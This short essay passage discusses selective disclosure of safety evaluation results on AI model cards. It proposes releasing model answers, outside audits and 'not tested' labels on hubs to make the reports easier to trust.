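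Even if tests were cheaper, publishers could still disclose results selectively. Hugging Face notes that publishers often produce the scores on their own cards. Chae and colleagues argue that selective disclosure is harder to sustain when the card, the use policy and the licence all have to agree. That seems too optimistic, because the same publisher chooses or writes all three. Chae and colleagues also suggest outside audits and checks by hubs, which would do more to prevent selective disclosure.

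Publishers can make their reports easier to trust by releasing the model's answers along with the scores, except for answers too dangerous to share. Anyone can then check the scores by relabeling a sample in an evening. But a publisher who reports 11 harmful answers about weapons currently looks worse than one who never tested for them, and few will release their answers while that is the case. A hub could remove much of this disadvantage by displaying "not tested" wherever a publisher leaves a safety result blank.
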